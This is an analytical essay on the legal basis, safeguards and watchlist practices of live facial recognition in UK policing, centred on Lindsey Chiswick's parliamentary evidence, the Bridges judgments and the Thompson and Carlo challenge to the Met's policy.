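# Lindsey Chiswick's case for the legal basis and safeguards of police facial recognition

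## What is live facial recognition, and what does Lindsey Chiswick argue about it?

Police use live facial recognition (LFR) to compare the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, a set of images of people they are looking for. The system alerts officers to likely matches. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) began trialling LFR in 2016 and using it regularly in January 2020. By March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used it, and the Home Office had announced plans to buy 40 more camera vans. No Act of Parliament deals specifically with LFR, but Lindsey Chiswick, who runs it at the Met and leads on facial recognition for police chiefs nationally, argues that the police may lawfully use it.

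### How the system works

Before a deployment, officers write an intelligence case explaining why they want to use the cameras at a given place and time, and they draw the watchlist from it. An authorising officer, in the Met a superintendent or above, then has to approve the plan. In evidence for the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Live facial recognition* (2023), Chiswick described an evening deployment in Croydon, south London, which had high rates of murder and knife crime that year. The watchlist contained people the Met sought for violence, other serious offences and outstanding warrants. Officers made seven arrests, for reasons ranging from suspected rape and burglary to a missed court appearance over a road traffic offence.

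The technical steps are much the same at every deployment. Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe them in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on the Met's LFR policy. Software turns the facial features in each watchlist image into a set of numbers, a "biometric template". The cameras film a small area, the "zone of recognition", and the software makes a template of every face that passes through it. The software then compares each new template with those on the watchlist and produces a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold the police have set in advance, the system issues an alert. Otherwise, it deletes the template at once, and the face stays blurred on the operator's screen.

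The threshold, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much evidence the system needs that two faces belong to the same person. POST gives 0.6 as the setting in some police systems. Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, which tested the Met's algorithm, told MPs in a hearing for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) that a higher threshold reduces false alerts but also correct ones. In the laboratory's live tests, the system recognised about 90% of the people it should have. At low thresholds, Mansfield's team found some evidence of bias against black people. Marion Oswald, a legal scholar at the Alan Turing Institute, told the same committee that at a setting of 0.56, 22 of the 33 people whom the system wrongly identified were black. A small change in the threshold may therefore alter who is at risk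 of a mistaken stop, though Mansfield believed that the Met did not operate at such low settings.

An alert is true if the person in front of the camera is the person on the watchlist, and false if not. POST reports that 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, so about one in 200 was false. It also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which must be a share of all the faces scanned, about three million, rather than of alerts. Neither figure includes people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert.

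Officers then decide how to respond to a match. Paul Roberts of NEC, which supplies the software, told the Lords committee that an officer in the van sees the camera image, the watchlist image and the score side by side on a large screen, and that officers on the street see the same on a device like a smartphone. The score shows whether the match is strong or only just cleared the threshold, "which is a maybe". There is no time for closer analysis because the person is walking away. The Home Office's immigration enforcement arm, which takes its definitions from the police, calls this step "adjudication" in its *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, and expects the officer to consider the subject, the system and the surroundings before deciding whether to approach anyone.

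*On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (The Star, 2026) describes two alerts in Victoria, central London, that led to different outcomes. After the first, officers briefly questioned a man and let him go; the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions on him, and there was no arrest warrant. Half an hour later, they handcuffed a second man and took him into custody.

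The police use facial recognition in two other ways. In retrospective facial recognition, investigators take an image from CCTV, a phone or social media after an incident and search for the face among stored police images. In officer-initiated facial recognition, which the Met calls "operator-initiated", an officer photographs someone in the street and checks the picture against a database on the spot. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group that campaigns against LFR, says 100 Met officers were trying this out by November 2026. Chiswick's legal argument in 2023 was mostly about live facial recognition.

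### Chiswick's posts and the two hearings

Chiswick knows the Met's LFR programme better than most people and is also answerable for it. She became the Met's director of intelligence in September 2018 and took over responsibility for LFR from a deputy assistant commissioner in November 2019. By May 2023 she was also the lead on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, the body through which UK police forces coordinate policy. She has been the Met's director of performance and insight since November 2024, although the BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says* still used her old title in July 2025. She kept responsibility for LFR after changing jobs, and The Star described her in May 2026 as both the national and the Met lead. She also gave the Met's evidence in the case that Holgate and Farbey decided.

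The Commons hearing took place on 24 May 2023. The Met had used LFR at the King's coronation earlier that month, with a watchlist of just over 10,000 images. The committee was examining the governance of AI in general, and Chiswick appeared beside Mansfield. MPs asked about accuracy, race and whether the police could one day link every camera in London to a watchlist. Chiswick said that this was probably technically possible but that "we are governed by the law", and she first laid out the legal basis for LFR while explaining that remark.

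On 12 December 2023 she appeared before the Lords committee, which was holding a short inquiry into LFR alone. The other witnesses were Roberts, Mark Travis of South Wales Police, and Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School and the critic on the panel. South Wales was then the only other force with its own system. The peers asked about the law more directly than the MPs had.

### The argument

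Baroness Chakrabarti, a human rights lawyer, questioned Chiswick about a diagram of the Met's legal position, which listed the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and the Data Protection Act. Chakrabarti pointed out that these Acts "do not create police powers of any kind; they constrain them", and asked where the power came from. Chiswick answered that it came from common law, the body of law made by judges through their decisions, with a "complex patchwork" of other laws underneath. Asked whether there was any specific legislative authority, Chiswick said, "No, there is not," but added that the courts had found common law sufficient in *Bridges*, a challenge to South Wales Police's use of LFR.

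The rest of the argument depends on that answer. The common law powers follow from police officers' duty to the public to prevent and detect crime. If those powers did not cover LFR, safeguards could not make up for it, because a safeguard only limits a power that already exists. Norfolk Police, like the Met, begin their own legal mandate from the absence of a dedicated Act and put common law first among their powers, although they add a code of practice under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.

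The three Acts limit how police can use live facial recognition. The Human Rights Act 1998 applies the European Convention on Human Rights in the UK, including Article 8, the right to respect for private life. The Data Protection Act 2018 requires a data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks to people's rights, before any high-risk processing of their data. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, the public sector equality duty, requires public bodies to have due regard to eliminating discrimination. Chiswick stressed to the Lords that this duty is continuous. In her view, the Met could not meet it with one laboratory test of an algorithm, so it reviewed its results after each deployment.

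None of these Acts specifies whether a superintendent should put a shoplifter on a watchlist in Oxford Street. Chiswick pointed instead to authorised professional practice (APP), the national guidance which the College of Policing issues, and to the Met's own published documents, which include an LFR policy, a legal mandate and assessments of the impact on data protection and equality. Chiswick told MPs that the national guidance was based on lessons from *Bridges* "because there is not a lot out there to go on". The remark was candid, but it also shows a weakness, because the police write most of the detailed rules themselves and can rewrite them. In September 2024 the Met replaced the policy documents in force at the time of the hearings, so the judges in 2026 examined a different text from the one Chiswick had defended.

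Chiswick named three bodies as checks on whether the police keep to the rules: the Information Commissioner, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, and the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, which has a seat on her LFR board. The Met had also accepted five conditions from the London Policing Ethics Panel and begun talking to the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Graham Stringer, an MP, asked whether anyone from outside verified the Met's claims about its technology, and Chiswick cited the National Physical Laboratory's tests, which the Met had commissioned. Another MP, Carol Monaghan, objected that Chiswick kept speaking of "guidance and advice", which is different from scrutiny. Chiswick wanted simpler arrangements, and told the Lords that she wished to be overseen by "a body with teeth".

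Regulators have since examined police use of the technology more closely. The Information Commissioner has audited five forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, one of the bodies on Chiswick's list, concluded in August 2025 that the Met's policy fell short of the standard that human rights law requires. The Met replied with a short version of Chiswick's argument, that the Court of Appeal had confirmed the common law power and the force had developed a careful policy for using it, according to the BBC's *Human rights regulator criticises Met's use of facial recognition cameras*.

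Finally, Chiswick told MPs that the technology "takes you only so far" and that officers decide what to do after an alert. They compare the two images, and if they do not think the faces match, they need not do anything. If they do, they go and talk to the person, and from then on it is ordinary policing under ordinary powers. Yeung agreed that an alert proves little, but she concluded that it does not amount to the reasonable suspicion the law requires for coercive powers, so a person who stops and shows identification is cooperating voluntarily. Travis accepted that an alert was no ground for arrest.

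The stop did not feel voluntary to Shaun Thompson, a community volunteer whom officers stopped near London Bridge in February 2024. The system had matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Holgate and Farbey recount that the officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove who he was and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. Although one case cannot show how officers usually behave, this one shows that an officer can doubt an alert and continue the stop anyway, which Chiswick's description leaves out.

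### Privacy, security and the polls

Chiswick sees a choice of values behind the law. "Ultimately, it comes down to a privacy versus security debate, doesn't it?" she told the MPs. She was personally relaxed about a camera briefly taking her biometrics if that helped to catch a wanted offender, but understood that others were not. She thought the police could contribute to the debate, but that it was not for her to lead it. She was firmer with the Lords, telling them that the balance was "absolutely fair".

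She supported this with opinion polls. In May 2023 she said she thought between 70% and 85% of the public backed police use of LFR, but added that the polling was some years old, needed renewing and depended on the question asked. In December she gave a range of 60% to 80%, from surveys over the previous three years. Baroness Sanderson, who lives in Brixton, raised the lasting damage stop and search has done there. Chiswick said a survey by the Mayor's Office showed broad support, but in specific community groups "that support starts to drop". She thought this was partly because people didn't know enough about the system, since those at local meetings often came round once officers had explained what it did and did not do.

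Later research also found majority support, towards the lower end of her figures. POST reports that the Home Office found in 2025 that 64% of the public supported facial recognition in policing and 11% opposed it. However, the question covered all police uses, not only live cameras, and the results give little indication of what the people most likely to encounter the cameras think.

Yeung told the Lords that the Met scanned 144,000 faces in 2022 and made eight arrests, and that each scan was a prima facie intrusion into someone's privacy. Chiswick replied that the scan was "fleeting and instantaneous" and that the system kept nothing of people who did not match. Yeung thought this missed the point, because scanning at such a scale can change what it is like to move about in public, however brief each scan is. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital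 safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from LFR in the year to September 2025. The benefits that Chiswick weighs against the intrusion have therefore grown, as has the number of faces scanned.

### Power, clarity and the case for a new law

Chiswick combines several questions that need separate answers. One is whether the police have the power to use LFR at all. The claimants in the 2026 case, Thompson and Big Brother Watch director Silkie Carlo, accepted that they do.

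The claimants objected to the rules governing how police use the technology. Any interference with Article 8 rights must be "in accordance with the law", which requires more than a legal power to act. The rules governing that power must be public and clear enough for people to foresee how the police may use it. They must also not leave so much discretion that the power's scope depends in practice on "the will of those who apply it". A force can have the power and still fail this test, as South Wales Police did in the Court of Appeal in 2020. Whether an interference is justified by what it achieves is a separate test, proportionality, which Holgate and Farbey were careful to keep distinct and the claimants did not raise.

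No court can settle whether Parliament should legislate even if the present arrangements are lawful. Holgate and Farbey wrote that they were concerned only with whether the Met had stayed within the law, not with the merits of LFR. In 2023, Chiswick doubted that a separate statute for each technology was the right approach, but she expected that the law would have to change in time. The government has since consulted on a new legal framework and said in November 2026 that it intended to legislate.

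## Does existing law give the police the power to use it?

Baroness Chakrabarti was right that none of the Acts on the Met's list gives the police a power to scan a crowd. Chiswick replied, in evidence to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, that the *Bridges* judgment and the appeal judgment had both found common law sufficient. The first judgment did, but the appeal court did not decide the question because the two sides no longer disputed it. The appeal court also declared that South Wales Police had used LFR unlawfully.

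### The two Cardiff deployments

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, brought the case with support from the campaign group Liberty. South Wales Police had started trialling LFR in 2017 and used it about 50 times in two years at large public events, scanning perhaps 500,000 faces.

Bridges complained about two occasions in particular. On 21 December 2017, the police parked a camera van in Queen Street, a busy shopping street, from 8am to 4pm. The watchlists held 919 people: one suspected of a serious crime, 382 wanted on warrants, and 536 others, in effect every suspect in the force's area. The system issued ten alerts, eight true and two false, and officers made two arrests. Bridges said he came within ten feet of the van and had seen no sign warning him of it.

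On 27 March 2018 the police pointed the cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition. Protesters had previously caused damage there and made two hoax bomb calls, and Bridges was among those protesting this time. The only alert correctly identified a woman who had a suspended sentence for a false bomb report at the previous year's event. Officers told their commander that she was there and took no further action.

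Nobody could establish whether the cameras had recorded Bridges, because the police no longer had the data. The police accepted that the cameras had recorded him, so that the courts could rule on the law.

### Where the power comes from

Bridges first argued, like Chakrabarti, that the police needed a specific statute. The High Court rejected this in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), his case against the chief constable and the Home Secretary. The two judges began with the constable's common law duty to prevent and detect crime, which carries a power to take steps to that end. Earlier cases had held that those steps include photographing people in the street and using the pictures, provided the police do so only for policing purposes and use the pictures reasonably. The judges then turned to *Catt* to decide whether LFR went further than the common law allows.

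*Catt* was a Supreme Court case of 2015 about a man who had been going to peace demonstrations since 1948, and whom the police had arrested twice but no court had convicted. The police kept notes of his attendance on an "extremism database". Lord Sumption held that the police have a common law power to obtain and store information for policing purposes, but that it does not cover "intrusive methods" such as entering private property or committing what would be an assault. (The European Court of Human Rights later found that the police had violated Catt's Article 8 rights, on the ground of proportionality, and left open whether the interference was in accordance with the law.)

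The High Court interpreted Lord Sumption's limit as applying to physical intrusion. Parliament had to legislate for fingerprints and DNA swabs because taking them would otherwise be an assault, whereas LFR involves no physical contact or entry into a home. The judges called the method "no more intrusive than the use of CCTV in the streets" and held that the police needed no new statutory power.

Statute does cover part of the operation. The watchlist images in the Cardiff deployments were custody photographs, which the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 expressly lets the police take, keep and use. Chiswick could have told Chakrabarti this, but it would not have helped her justify the cameras or watchlist pictures from other sources.

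The reading of *Catt* is open to challenge. Lord Sumption gave trespass and assault as examples, which do not fix the limits of the category. He was also dealing with records of one man's conduct at protests, which is very different from measuring the face of everyone in a shopping street. Earlier in the judgment, when discussing privacy, the High Court said that LFR "goes much further than the simple taking of a photograph". In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal then refused to treat LFR as analogous to photographs or CCTV. It was deciding how precise the rules had to be, so the refusal does not overturn the ruling on power, but that ruling relies on a comparison the higher court would not accept in the same case.

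There is also a good argument against reading "intrusive" to include intrusion on privacy. The police adopted CCTV, body-worn video and number plate cameras without new statutory powers, on the basis that the common law already covered them. A court that accepted the broader reading would have to explain why those devices were still lawful. It might also find that reading unnecessary, since Article 8 already requires the police to justify an intrusion on privacy whatever the source of their power.

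At the time, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner queried the legal basis for LFR, and the Biometrics Commissioner wrote that deployment was "running ahead of legislation". Karen Yeung, the legal scholar on the Lords panel, thought the law was so difficult to apply that the police could not do it properly without expertise in human rights, and that nobody was giving them enough guidance. One can accept these criticisms and still think that the common law power exists.

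Only the High Court had ruled in Chiswick's favour on whether the police have the power to use facial recognition. It decided the point after full argument, and the police are entitled to rely on its decision unless a higher court disagrees. The Court of Appeal said that it did not have to address the issue because the existence of the power was "common ground". An agreement between the parties is not a ruling, so the Met overstated its position in 2025 when it said that the Court of Appeal had confirmed the power. The claimants in the 2026 case also conceded that the power existed.

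### Why a momentary scan still counts

South Wales Police also argued that LFR did not interfere with Bridges's Article 8 rights at all, because people walking down the street can expect to be on camera and the system discards their biometric data almost at once without anyone seeing it. The High Court disagreed. The software extracts a template that singles out one person, as a fingerprint does, and this data is not public just because the face is visible, any more than a fingerprint is public because people can see the ridges on a fingertip. The court found that Article 8 rights are interfered with if the police capture, store and process biometric data "even momentarily".

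Chiswick replied to Yeung that the scan is "fleeting and instantaneous". In law, even a brief scan can be an interference, though its brevity can help to justify it. Brevity helped a good deal in Bridges's case, where the High Court thought the effect on him would have been very limited and the Court of Appeal called it negligible.

### What the Court of Appeal decided

Bridges argued five grounds in the Court of Appeal and won on three. The most important was that the interference with his rights was not in accordance with the law.

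The judges accepted that more intrusive measures need more precise rules. They placed LFR somewhere between the records in *Catt* and the blanket retention of fingerprints and DNA from people who had been acquitted or never charged. LFR was new and automated, used sensitive data, and mostly scanned people of no interest to the police. It therefore needed tighter rules than an officer with a camera, and South Wales's rules left the police too much discretion over who could be sought and where.

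One of the force's documents allowed a watchlist to include suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The last category could cover anyone the police were interested in. Another document described past deployments at all types of event, from concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas, but did not limit where the police could use the technology in future. It did not, for example, require officers to have reasonable grounds to think that someone on the watchlist would be there.

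The High Court had made some allowance because the police were still trialling the technology and their policies might improve. The Court of Appeal disagreed, saying that an interference is either in accordance with the law or not, even during a trial. It also said that the rules should require unmatched faces to be deleted immediately, whereas the force's policy only described this deletion.

A police force's own published policy can count as law for this purpose if it limits officers' discretion enough, and the judges did not require an Act of Parliament. This helps Chiswick's case more than the holding she cited to the Lords, because a force can fix the defect by rewriting its own documents.

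Bridges lost on proportionality. His lawyers wanted the court to weigh the intrusion on everyone the cameras had scanned, but the judges replied that a negligible impact does not become weightier because other people share it, and that the balance was not a matter of "simple multiplication". This passage counts against Yeung's point about the 144,000 faces the Met scanned in 2022, but less than it seems to. The judges had already found the use of LFR unlawful, so they did not need to decide proportionality. They also accepted that it may well be right to weigh the effect on everyone when the challenge is to a general policy rather than to two particular deployments.

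The two other successful grounds concerned the data protection impact assessment and the equality duty. The parties agreed that a declaration was the only remedy needed, and the court did not ban South Wales Police from using LFR again.

Chiswick's summary for the Lords left out this defeat. She had given a fuller account seven months earlier, when she told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that after *Bridges* the police had to justify where they deployed and whom they put on the watchlist. Her statement that common law is "sufficient" is right in the sense that the police need no statute to use the cameras, but *Bridges* shows that they need more than common law.

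### Data protection

Data protection law would apply to LFR even if Parliament had expressly authorised it. The Data Protection Act 2018 treats the use of biometric data to identify someone uniquely as "sensitive processing". South Wales Police accepted that this covered the people on the watchlist, but not the passers-by, whom it was not trying to identify. The High Court held that it covered both, because the software can compare two faces only if the template it makes of each one uniquely identifies a person. The police therefore need the same legal justification for scanning passers-by as for searching for people on the watchlist.

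Where people have not consented, the processing must be "strictly necessary" for law enforcement and must meet one of the conditions listed in the Act. The police must also have a policy document explaining how they comply and how long they keep the data. An EU advisory body had said that strict necessity called for "particularly solid justifications", but the High Court treated it as the same issue as proportionality and found it satisfied for the same reasons. CCTV alone could not have told officers whether someone on the watchlist was present, and during the trial LFR had led to arrests or other outcomes in 37 cases where existing methods had failed to find the person. For the listed conditions, the court relied on the common law duty to prevent and detect crime, so the common law supplied part of the justification for handling the data as well as the power to collect it.

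The Act also requires the processing to be "based on law". The Information Commissioner argued that it was not, because no clear and foreseeable rule governed LFR. The High Court rejected this argument for the reasons it had given on Article 8. The Court of Appeal later found fault with those reasons but declined to consider the Commissioner's argument because it fell outside the grounds of appeal. *Bridges* therefore leaves it unclear whether a force whose rules are too loose for Article 8 also breaches this part of the Act.

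The impact assessment failed because the rules on using LFR were too loose. South Wales Police had assumed in it that its use of LFR complied with Article 8. That was wrong, so the assessment missed the risks created by officers' wide discretion and proposed nothing to reduce them. The judges thought some of the other criticisms unfair, because the document did recognise that the cameras would scan large numbers of the public. A force can evidently write a conscientious assessment and still break the law if the policy it assesses is defective.

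Bridges lost his complaint about the policy document. The High Court had found it brief and lacking in detail but left the police to improve it with guidance from the Information Commissioner. The Court of Appeal agreed with that approach, and by then the force had revised the document.

### The equality duty

The public sector equality duty concerns the effort a public body makes to inform itself, so Bridges had to show that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. He did not have to prove that it was, and the Court of Appeal did not find that it was.

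The force relied on one of its constables, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts from about a year of deployments, 82 of them true and 208 false. About 98% of the people in each group were "white north European", and Edgell concluded that there was no sign of ethnic bias. The judges saw that this did not follow, because he did not know how many people of each ethnicity had walked past the cameras. Three false alerts for members of a minority would be a rate of 1% if 300 of them had walked past, but only 0.01% if 30,000 had. The system deletes the faces of people who do not match, which protects their privacy but also prevents the police from measuring bias on the street.

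The High Court had been reassured that an officer checks each alert before anyone acts on it. The Court of Appeal pointed out that people are also bad at identifying strangers, as judges routinely warn juries, and that the force learned nothing about the software from this check. NEC would not release details of the data it had used to train the algorithm. Paul Roberts, who later sat beside Chiswick at the Lords hearing, gave evidence that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that this was not enough to rule out bias. The judges did not decide who was right. They said that NEC might have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but that the duty belonged to the police, who could not delegate it.

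### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Met and South Wales Police now have a better answer, because they had the National Physical Laboratory test NEC's algorithm. Mansfield (2023) published the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. The laboratory recruited its own test subjects to get around the problem of the missing faces. The Met supplied a reference set of images far larger than a normal watchlist, which let the laboratory compare error rates between groups.

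Tony Mansfield described the findings to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The algorithm made no errors for any group in retrospective and officer-initiated searches. In live recognition, which is harder, detection rates were close to the overall 90% for every group. Asian women had the highest rate and black women the lowest, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

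False alerts were more troubling because they showed a bias against black people at low thresholds. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* presents the finding more favourably, reporting that at some settings the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

Chiswick told the Lords that the Met therefore knows how to operate LFR "in a non-biased way". Her claim is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. False alerts are rare at high thresholds, which makes it harder for a test to detect a difference between groups even if one exists. The test does show that the Met could choose its threshold knowing the risks, which South Wales Police could not do in 2017. This matters a lot because the equality duty concerns the process more than the outcome.

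Two responses to the test differed mainly in emphasis, and both are consistent with its results. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, in *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023), welcomed a substantial improvement in accuracy but wanted more oversight. Big Brother Watch (2023) said that the report confirmed significant race and sex biases, but acknowledged its finding that the police could use settings to reduce them.

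The laboratory tested the algorithm without the officers who act on its alerts. Mansfield thought officers might catch some of the algorithm's mistakes. They might also make their own. The Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) pointed to a framework that considers human inspection and data management alongside the algorithm.

### One false alert in 6,000 faces

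According to Chiswick, the laboratory's results led the Met to expect one false alert for every 6,000 faces (about 0.017%) with watchlists of the size it used, usually 8,000 or 9,000 images. The software compares each face with every image, so with a list of 9,000 this means one false alert in 54 million comparisons. At the same rate per face, the 144,000 faces that the Met scanned in 2022 would have produced 24 false alerts.

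The share of alerts that are false depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. Suppose 60,000 people walk past the cameras and ten of them are on the watchlist. With a detection rate of 90%, the system will find nine of the ten and issue about ten false alerts, so more than half of its alerts will be wrong even though it wrongly flags very few passers-by. If 100 of the 60,000 are on the watchlist, it will issue 90 true alerts and still about ten false ones. This may explain part of a disagreement at the Commons hearing, where the MP Dawn Butler said that 81% of the people whom LFR flagged were innocent, and Chiswick did not recognise the figure and spoke of how precise the technology was.

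Police have recorded fewer errors on the street than the laboratory's rate of one in 6,000 would predict. Mark Travis told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that South Wales Police had scanned 819,943 people in a year without an error, when that rate would produce about 137. The Met had ten false alerts among some three million faces in 2024–25, when the expected number was about 500. Chiswick credited updates to the algorithm, though a higher threshold or a shorter watchlist would also reduce the number. Ten false alerts are too few to show whether they fall evenly on different groups, so the police still need controlled tests.

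Such tests go out of date. Roberts said in evidence in *Bridges* that NEC typically released a new version of its algorithm every year, and Chiswick thought in December 2023 that the Met was on its third update. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) has since used the images it collected in 2022 to test a different company's system, Corsight's Apollo 4, but results for one supplier's software don't show how another's performs. Because the equality duty is continuous, as Chiswick stressed, a force that changes its algorithm has to look at the question again. It also has to consider the watchlist, which can be unbalanced even if the algorithm is fair. The Met kept no record of the ethnic make-up of its watchlists.

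## Do the published rules limit who is sought, where, and what is kept?

After *Bridges*, a police force that uses LFR needs published rules on whom it may look for and where. Chiswick told both parliamentary committees that the Met had such rules. The deployment she described most fully took place in Croydon on 7 December 2023, five days before she gave evidence in the Lords.

### One evening in Croydon

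The Met already had officers in Croydon for a wider operation before Christmas. Chiswick told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that the intelligence case rested on murder, knife crime and the violence against women that came with a growing nightlife. Staff compiled the watchlist by type of offence, taking everyone in the relevant categories, such as people wanted for violent robbery, rather than choosing individuals. The Met lets a superintendent approve the plan because that rank also authorises directed surveillance, in which officers covertly watch a particular person.

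Chiswick had explained the other steps to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in May. An engineer loads the list, and the superintendent or the commander in charge on the day must approve any late additions. The approval stage requires extra thought about children and disabled people. Officers put up signs before the point where the cameras can pick out a face, so that people can turn back. The system deletes unmatched faces at once, but a match can stay on file for 31 days, or longer if a court case requires it. The police delete the watchlist within 24 hours.

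The written rules largely support her account. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022), the part of the APP on who may be listed, tells forces to load the list no more than 24 hours before a deployment starts. The Met's September 2024 policy, which Holgate and Farbey quote at length, requires watchlists and unmatched templates to be deleted as Chiswick described. The Met had planned to publish an update by March 2026, but at the end of June its website still listed the existing documents as in force.

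The policy lets the Met keep all CCTV footage from a deployment for up to 31 days, although Chiswick told MPs that "we do not collect data on a live facial recognition deployment", apart from matches. Operators see unmatched faces only as a blur, but Holgate and Farbey do not say whether the stored footage is blurred too. If it is not, the police could in principle search it later with retrospective facial recognition.

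The signs also protect people less than Chiswick suggested. The MP Dawn Butler described someone who covered their face to avoid the cameras and received a £90 fine. Chiswick replied that she had seen many people turn round without trouble, but that stopping someone was "a policing decision". The signs don't give people much of a choice if avoiding the cameras gives officers a reason to stop them. Chiswick also said the Met talks to local people before each deployment. Computer Weekly reports a complaint that consultation in Lewisham in March 2024 was "minimal", with two weeks' notice for elected members. The Met's policy said only that such engagement "may be appropriate".

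### Who can be on a watchlist

Karen Yeung asked how the police had justified each of the 9,700 images on the watchlist for a deployment at Oxford Circus. Mark Travis of South Wales Police replied that senior officers approve the categories and the force's computer systems supply the names, without anyone looking at each person. Chiswick said the Met did the same. This deeply troubled Yeung, who thought a liberal democracy should justify every decision to use state power against an individual.

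Katherine Fletcher, an MP, worried that an officer might slip a picture of his ex-girlfriend into the system. Categories leave less room for that, because officers cannot fill the list by name. But the College of Policing also tells forces to check before each deployment that "all images meet the necessity and proportionality criteria for inclusion". The gravity of the offence and the chance of finding the person will vary a lot within any category, so a justified category does not show that everyone in it meets those criteria.

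The lists have also grown. In January 2020 the Met planned to list up to 2,500 suspects, mostly in cases of serious violence, gun and knife crime and child sexual exploitation, as the journalist Tony Thompson (2020) reported in *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition*. By 2023 the usual number was 8,000 or 9,000, and between September 2024 and May 2025 the average was 15,537.

Chiswick told MPs that each watchlist was "bespoke" to its deployment. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) makes this hard to believe. On 6 January the Met used a list of 16,843 people in Ilford, in east London, and one of 16,834 in Harrow, in the north-west. Two days later it used lists of 16,846 in Harlesden and 16,844 in Hammersmith. Lists so close in size probably contain mostly the same people.

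The policy helps explain the similarity. Chiswick had told MPs that there must be "some likelihood" of the people on a list being in the area, so she would leave off someone from Newcastle. At a crime hotspot, the policy links some people to the place, because the local command must be looking for them on reasonable suspicion of a type of offence that is a problem there. But it also allows the list to include anyone the Met suspects of a serious crime, anyone wanted by the courts, and offenders under special public protection arrangements, wherever in London they are likely to be. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that people wanted by the courts accounted for more than half of the arrests (549 of 962) in the year to September 2025.

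Yeung also saw a mismatch between the Met's talk of serious crime and its arrests in 2022, many of which were for shoplifting and minor drug offences. The Metropolitan Police's *Equality Impact Assessment* describes LFR as a way to stop "dangerous people who are wanted for serious criminal offences". Chiswick replied that what counts as serious depends on the place, and that prolific shoplifting and threats to staff are serious to a shopkeeper in Oxford Street. That is a reasonable view of police priorities, but a term whose meaning varies by place does not limit a watchlist. The 2024 policy is clearer but no stricter. It treats serious crime as its own category and separately lists the other offences that can put someone on a hotspot list, including theft, drugs and damage to property.

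Some people on watchlists are not wanted for any crime. Baroness Chakrabarti raised the list that Northamptonshire Police used for the Formula 1 weekend at Silverstone, with equipment on loan from South Wales. It had 790 names, and the police wanted to arrest only 234 of them. She was concerned that the other 556 might include protesters. Travis, who had authorised the loan, said that Northamptonshire had chosen the names because it believed people would try to enter areas where they could endanger lives. Later in the hearing, Chiswick said that a dissident would not be on a list unless wanted for a crime. When Chakrabarti reminded her of Silverstone, Chiswick accepted that she could not rule it out.

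The APP could well permit the Silverstone list, because it allows forces to include people who present a risk of harm to themselves or others. It also allows victims, witnesses and close associates of wanted people, by exception and with a written reason. Jacques (2022) reports in *‘Clear and comprehensive’ guidance on LFR should be commended despite concerns* that Fraser Sampson, then the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, called the plan to look for witnesses a "somewhat sinister development". The Met's policy is tighter. For a public event it requires reasonable suspicion of an offence or another listed ground, such as a court order or a terrorism conviction. Elsewhere it allows missing and vulnerable people and victims of serious crime, but its categories do not mention witnesses or associates. A protester's chance of being on a list therefore depends partly on which force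 runs the cameras.

### Children and missing records

Butler asked Chiswick for a demographic breakdown of the Met's watchlists. Chiswick said there was none, because the Met chose crime types rather than people, and that it had no policing purpose for keeping the lists to produce one. "But if you do not measure it, how do you know?" Butler asked. Butler had the stronger argument, because the Met could count the people in each group before it deletes a list and keep only the totals, which identify nobody.

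The APP already requires forces to document whether a list includes anyone under 18, anyone under 13, or anyone with a disability that could affect the system's performance. Young children are harder for software to recognise and tell apart, so officers must take legal and technical advice before asking to include a child under 13.

Biometric Update's *More missing children than transparency in UK police live facial recognition watchlists* reports that an investigation by Liberty and *The Times* found that under-18s, some of them under 12, had appeared on six forces' lists at least 1,600 times. One child may account for several appearances, and some of the children may be missing, which is a good reason to look for them. But the Met was among the forces that could not give full numbers, so nobody outside can tell whether it takes the extra care that Chiswick described.

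### Thompson and Carlo challenge the policy

Facial recognition led officers to stop Shaun Thompson in February 2024 while they were looking for his brother, whom a court wanted for breaching bail. The brother was accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Thompson eventually proved who he was with a picture of his passport on his phone.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo began their case that May. The Met was already reviewing its rules. It admitted that parts of them were unclear and issued new rules in September. It settled the original claim and agreed to pay Thompson, and the claimants challenged the new policy instead. The High Court therefore never decided whether the stop was lawful.

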